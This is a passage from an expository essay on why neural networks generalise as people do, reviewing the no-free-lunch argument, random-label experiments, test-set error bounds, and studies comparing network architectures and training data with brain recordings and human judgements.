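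Weighting all rules evenly is unrealistic for labels that come from people, because nearly all of the 2^(2^65,536) rules sort images in ways that no person could learn or describe. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a learner's failure on problems nobody wants solved doesn't matter. So the theorems don't make agreement with people impossible or even improbable. They do show that a learner must favour the kinds of rule that match people's answers if it is to agree with them on new cases, but they don't show how it comes to favour those rules.

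Ebtekar and colleagues argue that attributing inductive bias to experience with earlier problems, or to evolution, only moves the question back, because learning which bias to have is itself a learning problem. They imagine creatures that are each born with a fixed rule for answering numbers with numbers. The creatures face one number each day, and only those whose rules give the right answer survive. If every possible rule is equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can favour a useful bias only if some rules were already more common than others. In real evolution some presumably were, since molecules can compute some functions more easily than others. But people's inductive bias still needs an explanation as much as a network's does.

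### Networks that fit random labels

The counting argument covers all conceivable rules, but a real network might be unable to express most of them. If its architecture allowed only sensible rules, fitting the examples might be enough to produce agreement with people. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the labels on training images with random ones.

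The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network they trained was a reduced version of Inception, an image-recognition design, with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers. Trained on the true labels, it gave the right label for all the training images and 85.75 per cent of the test images. The researchers then gave every training image a random label, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled a truck, and trained the same architecture again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but it scored only 9.78 per cent on the test images, about what guessing gets with ten classes.

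Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on the correct ones. The network also fitted its labels perfectly when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception matched 95.20 per cent of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why these results troubled theorists. If a network could express only a limited family of rules, it could not fit most random labellings, so a close fit to real labels would be good evidence that it had found a real pattern. But the network in the experiment could apparently fit almost any of the 10^50,000 possible labellings of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

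Both runs used the same architecture, but only the network trained on the true labels agreed with people on new images. Architecture alone therefore doesn't produce that agreement, though it may still affect which rule a network reaches when the labels are real. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain network with three middle layers of 512 units on the true labels. It had about as many adjustable numbers as the small Inception and also fitted every training image, but it got only 52.39 per cent of the test images right, 33 points below the small Inception.

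*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on randomly labeled images still learn properties of those images, and that this sometimes helps when researchers later train them on real labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the network succeeded with real labels because of deliberate restraints, such as random cropping of the training images and a penalty on large weights. With both, the small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on the test images, only 3.3 points more than without them. Many researchers now think that gradient descent itself favours certain rules among those that fit the training data, often ones they describe as simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a preference for individual rules with success on new inputs.

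### What a test set adds

A builder who can't explain a network's agreement with people can still measure it. If the network is fixed and the test items are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be:

P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test items and ε is the margin of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 items, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. A network that matches the labels on 95.4 per cent of 10,000 fresh items therefore has a true agreement rate between about 94.0 and 96.8 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

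The formula doesn't include the number of possible rules. The counting argument places no limits on the answers to unlabelled inputs, whereas a test compares the model's answers with people's on a random sample of those inputs. It works like an opinion poll, which can be accurate without explaining why people vote as they do. The test items must not have been used to train or choose the model. If the builder picks the best of several training passes by their test scores, as happened with the textbook's digit network, the formula no longer applies as it stands.

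The margin also applies only to the overall rate. If one character in 200 is a barred 7, a network could misread every one and lose only half a percentage point. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the test items. A test on emeralds first observed in 1999 would have confirmed "green" and "grue" equally well.

A popular story about tanks illustrates the problem. In Yudkowsky's version, the US Army wanted a network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on another 100, all of which it classified correctly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new photographs. The researchers had taken their tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

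With 100 test items, Hoeffding's margin is about 14 points, so a perfect score would have correctly implied a true accuracy of at least 86 per cent on photographs from the same source. The Pentagon's photographs came from a different source, so even a million more test images from the original source wouldn't have revealed the fault.

Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that differ in the decade, the country, the number of photographs and the cue the network learned, and it finds no original report. The most likely source is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a talk in the 1960s, in which he suggested that a tank-spotting network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no evidence that anyone confirmed this. In 1964, the researchers Kanal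 and Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but they reported no such failure, and their method seems to have removed overall brightness from the images.

In 2011, Torralba and Efros took a program trained to recognise cars in ImageNet and tested it on cars from another collection. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent, because only part of what it had learned from ImageNet applied to the other images.

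Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the tank story in 1992 and concluded from it that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialisation if it is to share people's sense of how to generalise. Even if the story were true, it couldn't establish that, because one network's failure doesn't show what every successful network needs. But networks now often generalise as people do, at least on inputs from the same source as their training examples. An explanation of their success has to show why, of all the rules that fit the examples, a network's inductive bias leads it to one that people would also pick.

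## The argument that models agree with us because they are built like brains

A child who has heard a few things called yellow soon uses the word for other things, mostly the ones that adults call yellow. The examples alone can't explain this, because a lemon and a duckling share more than their colour. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced Goodman's puzzle about grue emeralds to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", the groups into which things fall in nature. On his account, people are born disposed to find some things more alike than others. Without this disposition, a learner could form no expectations, since every new thing would resemble the examples equally.

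The disposition also has to be much the same in everyone. If a teacher pointed at the lemon and the duckling, a pupil who cared far more about size than about colour would learn a different meaning for the word. Quine applied the same idea to words for feelings. When a learner looks joyful, someone says "joy", and after another lesson or two the learner uses the word for later states that feel similar. The teacher can't point to that similarity, so the learner has to supply it.

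Quine was writing about people. Extending his idea to learned models takes some further steps, and the whole argument can be set out like this:

1. Many rules fit any set of labelled examples, so the examples alone don't determine a learner's answers on new cases.
2. People who learn a word from the same few examples mostly agree on new cases because they share an innate sense of similarity.
3. They share this sense because their brains are built alike.
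4. Some learned models are built like human brains in the respects that produce it.
5. A learner built like a brain in those respects, and trained on people's labels, would share people's sense of similarity.
6. Therefore those models agree with people on new cases, and they do so because of the resemblance.

Premise 1 is the counting argument. Premise 2 is Quine's, and it fits children better than networks, because a child needs only a few examples of a word, while the textbook's digit network trained on 50,000 images. A network may learn from its examples some of what a child is born with. Premise 3 leaves out the rest of the body, which also affects what people find similar. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in the eye, and people who lack one kind find certain reds and greens alike, whatever their cortex is like. Ordinary cameras record three colours to match the usual three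 receptors, so a network trained on photographs gets some of the human sense of similarity from its input.

Saying that models agree with people because they are built like brains implies that they would agree less if they were built differently. If learners that are nothing like brains agree with people equally well after the same training, then the resemblance, even if real, doesn't explain the agreement.

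### What "built like a brain" could mean

A network resembles a brain in only some ways. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues advise researchers to say which features of a model they attribute to the brain. Nobody claims, for example, that a layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons. Some researchers attribute a network's hierarchy to the brain but not its way of learning. The brain-similarity explanation has at least three versions, depending on which features are supposed to matter.

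According to the wiring version, models share the detailed circuits of the human cortex. This is close to what the Dreyfus brothers thought a network would need. *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* (Sejnowski, 2020) describes how far networks are from it. The cortex has about 30 billion neurons in six layers, with a characteristic pattern of local connections. Its many cell types have specialised functions, its connections strengthen and weaken within seconds, and it reorganises itself during sleep. The units of a typical network are all much alike and do none of this. The digit networks lack such circuits but already agree well with people on fresh examples from the same source, which counts against the wiring version. A defender could still say that detailed wiring is needed for agreement on unfamiliar images or in the pattern of errors.

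According to the filter version, models and the visual system share a hierarchy of local filters. Units in the early layers each respond to a simple feature in a small patch of the image, and later units combine these responses over larger areas. This version would be less plausible if a network without local filters agreed with people as well as one that has them, after the same training, or if networks with local filters regularly generalised in ways that people don't. One result already mentioned favours it. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks of similar size on the same photographs, and the one with local filters did far better on the test images.

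The layered-units version requires only many simple, adjustable units in layers, which even the textbook's digit network has. This version would be weakened if a learner with no such units, such as a program that copies the label of the most similar stored example, agreed with people equally well. It is also weakened if layered networks trained on the same labels give very different answers on new inputs, because then the layers and units can't explain why a network gives the human answer. Golan and colleagues found many images on which digit networks disagreed with each other, so on unfamiliar inputs this version can be only part of an explanation.

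### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

The resemblance behind the filter version isn't a coincidence. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing the cats bars and edges. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others, which they called complex cells, responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell gets its input from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different positions.

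In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this idea into a network called the neocognitron. It alternates layers of "S-cells", which detect a feature at a particular place, with layers of "C-cells", which respond if the feature appears anywhere nearby. Later pairs of layers do the same with combinations of features. The neocognitron could recognise handwritten digits that were shifted or somewhat distorted. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with similar local filters on labelled digits from American zip codes. Such networks, called convolutional networks, were the dominant method for recognising photographs for several years from 2012.

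A filter in such a network is a small grid of weights. Suppose a 3-by-3 filter has −1 in each square of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. If white is 0 and black is 1, a patch with white on the left and black on the right gives 3, while a patch of one uniform shade gives 0. The filter therefore detects one kind of vertical edge. The program applies the same nine weights at every position, which on a 28-by-28 image means 26 × 26 = 676 positions. A pooling step then keeps only the largest result in each small neighbourhood, so the output often stays the same when an edge moves by a pixel.

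This gives the network an inductive bias before it has seen any labels. If a 7 moves slightly to one side, much of the network's internal activity stays the same, so it will tend to treat the shifted character as another 7, as a reader would. By contrast, each middle unit in the textbook's digit network has 784 separate weights, one per pixel, so what the network learns about a stroke in one place doesn't automatically apply two pixels to the right. This is the clearest case where a design taken from the visual system makes a network favour an answer that people also give.

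But the history shows only where engineers found the design, not that a brain-like design is necessary. Sejnowski points out that the Wright brothers learned about wings by closely watching gliding birds. The example supports his argument that engineers should study nature, but it also shows that a borrowed feature can work for reasons unrelated to its origin. A wing produces lift because of how air flows around it, and tolerance of small shifts helps a digit reader because people write digits in slightly different places.

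### How researchers predict neurons from a network

Another argument for the resemblance comes from recordings of brain activity. Researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network, then test whether the network's activity predicts the animal's. For each recorded neuron, they look for a weighted sum of the network's units that matches it:

predicted response to image i = b + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + wₚxᵢₚ

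Here xᵢ₁ to xᵢₚ are the activities that image i produces in the p units of one layer. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to the neuron's responses to some of the images. They then keep these values fixed and predict the neuron's responses to the held-out images.

The score also has to allow for noise, because a neuron doesn't respond identically to each showing of the same image. If 80 per cent of the variation in its responses is repeatable and the network predicts 40 per cent of the total variation, the network has predicted half of what any model could. This fraction, the share of explainable variance predicted, is the usual measure of brain predictivity.

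Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, applied this method to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. They recorded from 168 IT sites in monkeys viewing 5,760 images of animals, chairs, faces and other objects, shown in many positions and poses on unrelated backgrounds. They also generated thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters.

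Networks that were better at sorting the objects into eight categories were also better at predicting IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks chosen at random and 0.78 among networks a search procedure had chosen for accuracy. Accuracy was much more closely related to brain predictivity than any single architectural setting was. The best network chosen for accuracy predicted IT as well as the best network chosen for predicting the recordings.

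Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network, which they chose for its accuracy on a separate set of objects, without using neural data. It recognised the test objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double that of the best earlier models. Its middle layers predicted V4 well, an area that supplies much of the input to IT.

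IT neurons respond differently to chairs and faces, so Yamins and colleagues tested whether accurate classification alone is enough to predict IT activity. They used a hypothetical model whose only information was each object's category. It predicted IT activity better than chance but significantly worse than the network did. They concluded that accuracy and a hierarchical architecture together produce IT-like activity, and that neither is enough alone.

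The evidence that architecture matters here is weaker than the evidence that accuracy does. Every network in the search was a hierarchy of local filters, so the search couldn't test what happens without one. The hypothetical classifier had no such hierarchy, but it didn't process images at all. A fairer comparison would need a network with a different architecture that recognises objects equally well, and none was tested.

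In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned this kind of test into a public ranking called Brain-Score. A network's score combines how well it predicts neural responses in several visual areas with how closely its recognition behaviour matches people's. More accurate networks generally scored higher, but the relationship weakened among the most accurate ones, so greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a closer match to the brain.

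Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the internal activity of language models also predicts people's brain activity as they read or listen to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word were generally better at predicting brain activity, and for some of the recordings the best models came close to the limit set by noise. These models were transformers, in which the activity for a word can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. Their success doesn't support the filter version of the argument, because they have no hierarchy of local filters. It is compatible with the layered-units version, but also with the view that training to predict words is what matters.

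### Buckner on abstraction and Hasson on direct fit

Brain predictivity doesn't explain why a shared architecture would lead to shared answers. In 2018 the philosopher Cameron Buckner offered a reason for convolutional networks, starting from an old puzzle about abstract ideas. John Locke thought people form a general idea of a triangle from particular triangles. But every particular triangle is either equilateral or not, and either right-angled or not, so it is hard to say what the general idea looks like.

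Buckner answers that a mind can repeatedly transform each particular triangle until the differences that don't matter have mostly disappeared, so it doesn't need a picture of a general triangle. In a convolutional network, filters detect features and pooling discards their exact position, so photographs of a chair from different angles produce similar activity in the late layers. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction and argues that simple and complex cells in the cortex do something similar. If he is right, a network and a person could group the same new objects together because both ignore the same differences.

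This is the most specific account of how the filter version could work. It shows that the shared operations could produce human-like groupings, but doesn't rule out that other operations could too. Pooling also explains tolerance of small shifts much better than it explains why people call both a beanbag and a throne seats. The network has to learn from labels which differences matter for a grouping like that.

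Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, also put brains and networks in one family, though for a different reason. They accept that the two can differ considerably in their circuits, how they learn and what they optimise. But they argue that both adjust a huge number of connections to fit a huge number of experiences, without working out the underlying rules. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections.

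Such a system is unreliable far outside its experience, but if that experience is dense and varied enough, nearly every new case lies between familiar ones and the system can interpolate. Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a network with 140 million adjustable numbers, trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It could group pictures of people it had never seen. They expect that it would recognise East Asian faces poorly if it had trained only on Western ones, much as people tend to be worse with faces from groups they rarely meet. They also predict that training it on about 5,000 people, roughly as many as a person knows, would make its performance more human. In both predictions the architecture stays the same and the training examples determine how the network generalises.

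Direct fit is therefore a version of the layered-units view in which the architecture contributes little. It also leaves Quine's problem unsolved, because whether a case lies "between familiar cases" depends on how nearness is measured. Compared pixel by pixel, a photograph of someone in shadow may be closer to one of a stranger in shadow than to one of the same person in sunlight. FaceNet had to learn a different measure, under which pictures of one person lie close together. Dense examples help a learner find such a measure, but they don't fully determine it. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels show how little flexible fitting guarantees by itself.

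### Whether a good fit identifies the right model

A network that worked as the brain does would predict brain activity, but so might one that works differently. Predicting brain activity is still evidence of a shared mechanism, and the evidence is stronger the worse the alternatives would do. With enough freedom to choose the weights, different networks may all predict it well.

In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) found that all the architectures performed equally well in each brain region they examined, once the networks had been trained and fitted to the data. They suggest that the networks' shared deep hierarchy of local filters matters more than their differences. That would be consistent with the filter version, but the fitting may instead have hidden differences that matter.

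Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how much fitting can hide, using a setting in which the right answer was known. They started with 20 image networks and the THINGS collection, in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. For each network, they fitted a linear transformation that remixed the activity in its last layer, so that its choices matched 4.5 million human choices as closely as possible. The similarity S of two pictures was the inner product of their transformed activities (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The probability that picture a is the odd one out was

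P(a) = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T))

where S_bc is the similarity of the other two pictures and T controls how random the choices are. Suppose a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to a candelabra. With T = 1, the model picks the candelabra 79 per cent of the time, and with T = 2 it does so 58 per cent of the time. Avitan and Golan set T so that each network's choices varied as much as people's do.

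Avitan and Golan then used one network as a stand-in for people. They had it generate a set of artificial choices, then tested how well all 20 networks, including that one, could predict them. For each network, they fitted a new transformation from scratch and tested it on choices about images that hadn't been used in the fitting. If the method works, the network that generated the choices should predict them best. They repeated this with each network as the generator and with 30 random samples of images, for a total of 600 tests at each dataset size.

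When the networks were fitted to a few thousand choices, the one that had produced the choices fit best less than 20 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for a random guess. With 100,000 choices it fit best less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, still less than 80 per cent. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The mistakes followed a pattern, because one network, a version of CLIP trained to match images with captions, repeatedly fit best when another had produced the choices.

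The result most relevant to the brain-similarity explanation concerns types of architecture. Avitan and Golan added ten networks and tested only whether the best-fitting network was of the right type, convolutional or transformer. It was in 70.3 per cent of contests, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So a researcher who picked the network that best fit millions of human choices would often be wrong about whether the source used local filters.

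The transformation seems to cause much of the difficulty in identifying the source network. Networks whose object similarities had to change most to fit the human data were generally the hardest to identify afterwards. When Avitan and Golan restricted the fitting, they could identify the source more reliably, but the networks predicted people's choices less well. Researchers who aim for the highest possible score therefore lose some ability to tell which network is right.

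The study used choices about objects, not neural recordings. Avitan and Golan say its results can't show how large the problem is for neural data, since a recording of many neurons contains more information than a single choice among three pictures. But their test was easier than the real task in one respect, because the candidates always included the right answer, and no candidate network is an actual human brain.

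### Which similarities count

Some researchers avoid fitting weights by using representational similarity analysis. They measure how much the brain's activity pattern differs between each pair of images, do the same for the network, and check whether the two sets of differences match. But this requires a measure of difference, and Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that the common measures pick out different mechanisms and that the method doesn't show which mechanism is relevant to recognising objects.

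Suppose three images produce the activities (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 2, 1) in three neurons. The first two patterns are perfectly correlated, because the second is twice as strong as the first, while the first and third are perfectly negatively correlated. But the first pattern is closer to the third in straight-line distance (2.8) than to the second (3.7). Which image is most like the first depends on whether the rest of the brain uses the overall strength of the response, and a researcher has to know or assume the answer before comparing the patterns.

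Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, raise a similar doubt about weighted sums. The sum that best predicts a neuron's response may include activity that the network doesn't use to recognise the object. For instance, network units that respond to texture can predict a neuron that responds to shape, because shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs.

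A network may also fit the brain well because both learned the same task. To recognise a chair from any angle, a system must discard the angle and keep what distinguishes chairs from tables. Two systems that succeed will have something in common at that stage, however they are built, and theorists have argued that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. The results from Yamins and colleagues fit this explanation well, since accuracy predicted IT better than any feature of the architecture did. On this view, training produces both the network's resemblance to the brain and its agreement with people, so the resemblance doesn't explain the agreement. The category test shows that IT contains more than category labels, but learning to recognise objects across many views may produce that additional structure too.

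### The defenders' replies

Defenders don't have to claim that a network copies the brain in detail. All scientific models leave things out, as Colaço and colleagues stress, and the fair test of a model is whether it is accurate about the features its builders attribute to the brain. This is a good answer to critics who dismiss networks for lacking cell types or sleep, but it doesn't help the wiring version of the argument, which does attribute such details to the models.

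Some researchers have gone beyond fitting networks to brain recordings and used them to control brain activity. Grujičić and Illari discuss a 2019 experiment in which Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design artificial images that would activate chosen sites in macaque V4 more strongly than any natural image had. Many of the images worked, although they looked nothing like the photographs used to fit the network. If the network had matched the brain only by accident on ordinary photographs, the match would probably not have held for these images.

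In 2022 Sexton and Love replaced the activity in one layer of a network with recorded brain activity, translated by a linear map, and checked whether the network could still name the object. This tests whether the activity shared by the brain and the network is useful for recognition. The substitution worked best in the network's late layers for every visual area they tried, even the early ones. That conflicts with the usual matching of early layers to early areas, which Bashivan and colleagues had relied on when they used a middle layer to control V4. Grujičić and Illari conclude that both experiments improve on fitting alone, but that explaining how the brain recognises objects will require a consistent account of which part does what.

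In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena, Yamins and colleagues (2025) respond to the complaint about flexible fitting. Brains differ from one another, so no model could match all of them neuron for neuron. The researchers propose finding the strictest kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's, then using the same kind of mapping to compare a model with an animal. A model passes if this comparison can't distinguish it from another member of the species.

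Researchers also map between the network and the brain in both directions. A large network may contain everything needed to predict a set of neurons, along with many units that have no counterpart in the brain. When researchers predict the brain from the network, they can give these surplus units a weight of zero. When they predict the network from the brain, the surplus units lower the network's score because nothing in the recordings predicts them.

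Thobani and colleagues judged each kind of mapping by whether it made the same brain area look alike in different subjects and different areas look different. If a is the average dissimilarity between an area and the same area in others, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 give 0.75. In brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs, an ordinary linear map scored best. A strict method that pairs individual units scored lower because it didn't make the same area look alike in two people. In recordings from 31 mice, a linear map adjusted for the way neurons turn input into firing also scored higher than the strict method. Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction needn't conflict with correctly identifying brain areas.

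Avitan and Golan found a sharp trade-off between the two, but they were identifying something different. Thobani and colleagues mostly asked whether a mapping can distinguish one brain area from another, while Avitan and Golan asked whether it can identify which of 20 networks produced some data. A mapping could do the first well and the second poorly, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The two groups also partly agree about the remedy, since Avitan and Golan suggest using variation between individuals to limit the fitting.

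Thobani and colleagues found that their method separates some networks that ordinary fitting doesn't. They compared standard networks with topographic ones, in which training also encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring cells in the visual cortex do. The two kinds predicted brain responses about equally well, but brain responses predicted the topographic networks clearly better than the standard ones. The researchers note that predictions from brain to network may be sensitive to how few neurons a recording captures.

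Their simulations also show that a score well short of perfect, such as 48.5 per cent, doesn't necessarily mean that a model has the wrong architecture. The simulations compared trained copies of one network that differed only in their random starting numbers and the order of the training images. In the middle layers, a linear map predicted one copy from another only moderately well.

These replies make it more credible that some networks resemble the visual cortex in ways that other networks don't. But Thobani and colleagues measured how well networks match brains, not whether the networks that match better also answer more like humans on unfamiliar images. Supporting the brain-similarity explanation would require showing that they do, in networks with different architectures but the same training.

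## What changes when the architecture or the training data is varied

If models' answers match people's because of the models' architecture, changing the architecture should change how well they match. The cleanest test would be to train networks with very different architectures on the same examples with the same objective, then compare their answers with people's on new cases. Training hundreds of networks is expensive, so most researchers compare networks that other groups have published. Those networks usually differ in several ways, so researchers look for subsets that differ in only one.

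### Reading a network's choice of odd one out

Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for such subsets among dozens of image networks, using the THINGS triplets in which people choose the picture least like the other two. An image network doesn't make such choices, so the researchers inferred them from its internal activity. Each picture produces a list of numbers in one of the network's last layers. The similarity of two lists x and y is

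cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the inner product of the two lists, and ‖x‖ is the square root of x · x. The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the remaining picture is the network's odd one out. Suppose a cat produces (3, 1), a dog (2, 1) and a candelabra (0, 2). The cat and the dog have a similarity of 0.99, the cat and the candelabra 0.32, and the dog and the candelabra 0.45, so the network's choice is the candelabra. Its score is the share of human responses that its choices match, for which the human ceiling is about 67 per cent.

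Networks that were better at naming ImageNet photographs were barely better at predicting which of three pictures people would leave out. The correlation was 0.099, so ImageNet accuracy accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in the scores. To check whether the task itself was the reason, Muttenthaler and colleagues made other triplets, with two pictures from one broad category and a third from another. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and success at spotting the picture from the different category was 0.70.

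The researchers also adjusted each network by fitting a linear transformation to some of the human choices, and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Three comparisons among the adjusted networks bear on architecture:

| What differed | What stayed the same | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Adjusted odd-one-out score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional architectures | images and objective | 71.7–80.8 | 55.0–56.1 |
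| the objective | images and architecture | 76.9–78.2 | 49.9–56.7 |
| five convolutional networks and three vision transformers | captioned images and objective | 73.3–83.9 | 59.9–61.1 |

The score varied by about one point across architectures, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied by nine points. Across training objectives, it varied by almost seven points while ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The lowest-scoring objective was squared error, the same kind used to train the textbook's digit network.

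The 16 architectures in the first comparison are all convolutional, so it can't show what happens without local filters. The third comparison includes vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let the activity for each patch draw on every other patch. All eight networks in that comparison are versions of the caption-matching network CLIP, and the transformers' scores (60.5 to 60.7 per cent) fall within the range of the convolutional networks' scores.

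Vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone did worse, with adjusted scores of about 48 to 51 per cent. Their architecture may explain this, but so may other differences in how they were trained. Two published versions of one convolutional network, ResNet-152, scored 56.0 and 50.7 per cent, although both were trained on ImageNet with the same basic objective. Details of training can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between these transformers and the 16 convolutional networks.

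The adjusted networks that scored highest, between 60 and 61.5 per cent, had trained on captioned images or on a private collection of about three billion labelled ones. Among the caption-trained networks, the number of training images ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion with little effect on the score. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that more images alone would close the remaining gap. They found similar patterns in two other experiments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together.

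### Learning from the same few examples

People doing the odd-one-out task don't have to learn anything. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, came closer to the situation Quine described, in which a learner has to extend a few examples to new cases. They asked 91 people to deliver pictured objects to one of two dinosaurs with different tastes. The right choice depended on how metallic the object was, or how closely it was related to food or to animals, and this property varied by group. Participants weren't told the property, only whether each delivery was correct. No picture appeared twice in the 120 trials, so they had to generalise every time.

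For each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's activity for the pictures a participant had already seen, along with the right answers. The classifier then predicted the answer for the next picture from the same labelled examples the participant had, and the researchers could measure how well its predictions matched the participant's choices. In a second task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn as much reward as possible.

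Almost all of the 86 networks predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP took the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the reward task. The researchers had defined the correct answers with a list of features derived from human similarity judgements. In the dinosaur task, 16 networks predicted people's choices better than this list did, and 14 of them were versions of CLIP.

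Networks trained on more images predicted people better (rank correlation 0.52). So did larger networks (0.48), although Muttenthaler and colleagues had found no relationship with size. CLIP's advantage could have come from its enormous training set. To test this, Demircan and colleagues compared vision transformers that another group had trained on one collection of captioned photographs with three different objectives: matching each photograph with its caption, matching two altered copies of the same photograph, and both together. At each size, the networks that matched captions predicted people better than the ones that matched altered copies, and the networks trained to do both did best. The architecture was the same, so it can't explain the difference. The objective may not fully explain it either, because captions give a network information that altered copies don't.

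### Squares, parallelograms and the size of the training set

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, tested whether neural networks represent the same differences between shapes that people see. They used 11 four-sided shapes, ranging from a square to completely irregular quadrilaterals. In an earlier experiment, people had looked for the one shape that differed from the others in a display. The faster and more accurately they found it, the more different the two shapes must have looked. Pajot and colleagues compared these perceived differences with the distances between the activity patterns the shapes produced in each network.

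The best networks reached a correlation of almost 0.9 with the human differences, where the reliability of the human data allowed a maximum of 0.99. All the networks trained on LAION-2B, the largest collection in the study, did much better than those trained on the standard ImageNet collection.

To estimate how much each of four factors mattered, Pajot and colleagues fitted an equation that used them to predict a network's correlation with people. They then shuffled the values of one factor at a time among the networks and measured how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the size of the training set lowered R², the share of variation that the equation explained, by 0.84. Shuffling the type of architecture lowered it by 0.23. Shuffling the number of parameters or the training method made almost no difference.

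Vision transformers had an advantage over convolutional networks, but they are also more recent and benefit more from large training sets than older convolutional networks do. When Pajot and colleagues compared vision transformers only with ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design meant to benefit from large training sets in the same way, architecture no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.17). Leaving out the older networks also made the comparison smaller, so a modest advantage might have gone undetected.

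Pajot and colleagues also used two less restricted tasks. In one, people had to remember a geometric shape and find it among six. The networks again predicted people's behaviour better than the rival model, which described shapes by rules. In the other, the networks had to connect photographs with very schematic drawings, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle, and they did worse than people. The size of the training set was the main factor in all three tasks.

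Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) examined the same question for brain predictivity in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*, comparing 224 networks using recordings of people looking at photographs. When other factors were held roughly constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted the visual cortex almost equally well, and differences in the training images had the largest effect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, by Qian, Geisler and Wei, summarises the study as finding that training on ImageNet's objects gave a much better match than training only on places or faces, but that using a larger version of ImageNet didn't improve the match significantly. The content of the images therefore seemed to matter more than their number, whereas Pajot and colleagues found a strong effect of number. Both results may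 be right, since the first concerns brain responses to photographs and the second concerns judgements about plain shapes, which ordinary photographs seldom show.

Conwell and colleagues found that networks with clearly different internal activity could predict the brain equally well, and suspected that the usual methods for linking networks to brains are too flexible. Avitan and Golan later found the same problem when predicting human choices. So even if different architectures predict the brain equally well, that doesn't prove that architecture has no effect.

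### Features that different networks share

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked at separate features within each network instead of giving the network one overall score. They broke down each layer's activity into principal components, which are weighted combinations of units, chosen so that the combinations vary independently across a large set of images. Some components may respond mainly to pictures of people or food, while others may not match any category people can name.

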